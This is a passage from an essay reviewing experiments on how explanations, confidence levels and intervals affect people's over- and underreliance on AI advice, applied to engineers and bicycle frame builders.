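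The house-price study has a similar limit. In its last part, participants chose whether they or the AI would estimate the price of each of 30 more houses. Their chance of winning a £50 gift card depended on their accuracy. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations. This difference disappeared for houses with three of the ten features hidden, where all groups chose the AI more than half the time.

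Relying on the AI was often sensible, since people tended to make larger errors when they trusted their own estimates. But someone who leaves more of the house estimates to a fairly good model can make smaller errors on average without learning to recognise the model's mistakes. Röber and colleagues state that they would have to vary the AI's accuracy to find out whether the extra reliance was justified.

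A better measure starts with the decision a person makes before seeing any advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) describe two such measures from earlier research:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which a person adopts right advice after a wrong first decision.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which a person keeps a right first decision despite wrong advice.

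Higher values are better for both measures, which are how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice. An explanation that makes people follow all advice raises the first and lowers the second, so researchers can distinguish it from one that helps people tell good advice from bad.

Casolin and colleagues tested 274 people with explanations that highlighted features, showed examples, or did both. None of these explanations improved any form of reliance compared with giving the same advice without an explanation. People who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

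Other studies that Casolin and colleagues review have conflicting results. In one, explanations based on features helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. In another, examples helped people recognise wrong advice, while feature explanations had no significant effect. In a third, people were more accurate with examples, although they often said feature explanations were easier to use. No single format seems likely to produce better decisions in every task.

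### Confidence levels

A confidence level is a simple uncertainty display that shows how sure the AI is of its answer. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested confidence levels and five other aids on people planning meals for someone with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with an AI suggestion, and finally with both the suggestion and one of the six aids.

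The researchers counted how answers changed after people saw the AI's suggestion:

| Change in the person's answer | AI right (1,674 answers) | AI wrong (486 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then still right | 1,131 | 109 |
| Right, then wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong, then right | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong, then still wrong | 281 | 264 |

People whose first answer was wrong adopted correct advice from the AI in 200 of 481 cases, a relative AI reliance of 42%. They kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice in 109 of 203 cases, a relative self-reliance of 54%. Overreliance and underreliance were therefore both common in the same task. The share of correct answers rose from 65% to 68%, but 77% of the AI's suggestions were correct.

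The 18 people who then saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004). They also rated the AI as more accurate than before, but their trust in it did not change significantly. This suggests that an aid can improve decisions without simply making people trust the AI more.

However, the gain may not have come from the AI's confidence alone. The same display showed an estimate of the person's own confidence for comparison, and the aid always came last, after people had considered the question twice. Chen and colleagues also compare the six aids inconsistently, reporting in one paragraph that visual explanations improved accuracy significantly and in another that they did not. The study is therefore weak evidence for preferring one aid to the rest.

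Higher accuracy also does not necessarily mean that people rejected more bad advice. Suppose an aid made the people in the table follow a further 10% of suggestions that contradicted their first answer, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. They would correct another 48 of the 481 wrong first answers for which the advice was right, but abandon another 20 of the 203 right first answers for which the advice was wrong. The number of right answers would rise by 28, although people would be no better at telling good advice from bad.

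A confidence level or an interval can help people spot wrong advice only if it tends to show more uncertainty when the advice is wrong. An interval takes more work to use, because the builder has to compare it with the required 1.5 before deciding.

### Why explanations may persuade

Casolin and colleagues report that several earlier papers attribute overreliance to the mere presence of an explanation. On this view, people treat any explanation, regardless of its content, as a sign that the system is competent, and they stop examining the advice. For example, a builder might accept a frame because the recommendation comes with a rule, without asking whether the rule makes sense.

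The insulin experiment fits this view, since people followed more advice when it came with an explanation but did not make better decisions. The participants knew little about diabetes, though, so they may have been unable to find faults in what they read. They may also have followed the explained advice because it sounded reasonable, which would mean that the content mattered.

The example brackets help test whether the mere presence of an explanation makes people accept more suggestions, because they had almost no content as explanations. The researchers chose them at random apart from their rank, and one participant noticed little connection between the examples and the parts. The median acceptance rate was 62% both with and without the examples. The groups were small, and participants could also see each bracket's mass and displacement, so this is evidence only against a strong effect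 in people who have other information to use.

Casolin and colleagues object that the mere-presence view cannot account for cases in which explanations help. They favour a cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people decide whether using an explanation to check the advice is worth the effort. According to Casolin and colleagues, five studies found that explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and that people used them more when accuracy earned a larger reward.

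For a builder, the comparison could look like this:

chance that the advice is wrong × share of errors the explanation exposes × cost of an accepted error > cost of reading and checking

Suppose 20% of recommendations are wrong, checking the explanation exposes 60% of the errors, and a weak frame causes a loss of 20 units. Checking then prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.6 × 20 = 2.4 units per recommendation, before subtracting losses from false alarms. If checking takes half an hour of work worth 0.5 units, a rational builder would check. In an online experiment where an error causes a loss of only 0.1 units, the expected saving is 0.012 units, and the same person would probably skip the explanation.

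The account also implies that an explanation is not worth checking if it cannot reveal the error, for example that the simulation used too small a load, even if the wording is simple or people are offered a reward.

People may also misjudge these quantities. Someone who wrongly believes that an explanation would reveal any error may read it, find nothing odd, and accept the advice more confidently. Cost-benefit reasoning and undue persuasion can therefore occur together. To separate them, an experiment would need to vary both the content of the explanation and the reward for accuracy.

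A more radical response is to have experts verify a model's outputs against established knowledge and real-world results instead of relying on explanations added after the fact. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue for this in their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* because they consider such explanations a poor basis for trusting complex models such as deep neural networks. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can depend on consistent performance even if nobody understands how the model works.

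This proposal suits a bicycle frame better than many other uses of AI, because the builder can simulate the frame and then load a prototype. But a tool that proposes thousands of frames gives the builder far more than anyone can simulate, so the builder still has to choose which to verify. A wide interval or an odd rule could guide that choice even if it could not justify accepting the frame. Afroogh and colleagues do not reject such secondary uses of explanations, and mention finding faults in a model as one.

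### From lay participants to engineers

Most of these experiments used people with no special knowledge of the task. Engineers can check an explanation against what they know about materials and structures, so the same explanation might help them find more errors. If it does, experiments with lay participants underestimate how much explanations help engineers.

Experts can also do worse than non-experts. Nandy and colleagues cite forecasting experiments in which experts were less accurate because they gave too little weight to an algorithm's advice. In their own experiments, people who rated their knowledge of structural mechanics more highly did not choose significantly better brackets. Findings from general tasks also do not always apply to engineering. In one study Nandy and colleagues cite, people who lost confidence in themselves became more likely to follow poor AI advice, but in a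 similar study with an engineering task, lower self-confidence was associated with accepting fewer suggestions.

The participants in the bracket experiments could also see the simulated mass and displacement of both designs, so they could judge a suggestion by comparing known values. A builder using a surrogate model usually has only predicted values, which may themselves be wrong. Access to the simulated values may explain more of the engineers' independence than their training does. Given only a predicted safety factor and a fluent explanation, they might accept as much wrong advice as other people.

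Nandy and colleagues point out that real engineering models may make subtler errors than suggesting an entirely wrong design. They also warn that their participants had no experience designing jet engine parts, and that real design decisions take longer and involve more context.

Engineers may also have more at stake. Röber and colleagues paid each participant £1.50, plus the chance of a gift card, while an engineer may have to defend a decision to a regulator. On the cost-benefit account, engineers should therefore study explanations more carefully, and the long checks that Shah and colleagues describe suggest that some do. But engineering explanations can take more effort to read. A frame in the FRAMED data has 37 features, compared with ten for a house in the price experiment, and someone with a queue of designs to approve may not have time to consider every feature.

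The tools in these experiments were wrong unusually often. The insulin system was right for 67% of decisions, the bracket tool for 71% and the meal planner for 77%. Nandy and colleagues note earlier evidence that trust begins to fall when accuracy drops to about 70%, so their participants might have followed more suggestions from a better tool. If only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, an engineer could see 30 in a row without a mistake and have little reason to stay alert. This is very hard to study in an experiment with 30 decisions per person, because many participants would never see a wrong recommendation.

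Builders also get feedback more slowly than the participants in these two studies, and on only some of their decisions. Röber and colleagues told participants the true price after each of the first 40 houses, and the insulin participants learned during practice which of their decisions were wrong. A builder who accepts a faulty frame may discover the error when it breaks, but a builder who rejects a sound frame and never tests it does not find out that the advice was right. The builder would then see examples of overreliance but none of underreliance, and could come to reject more and more good advice.
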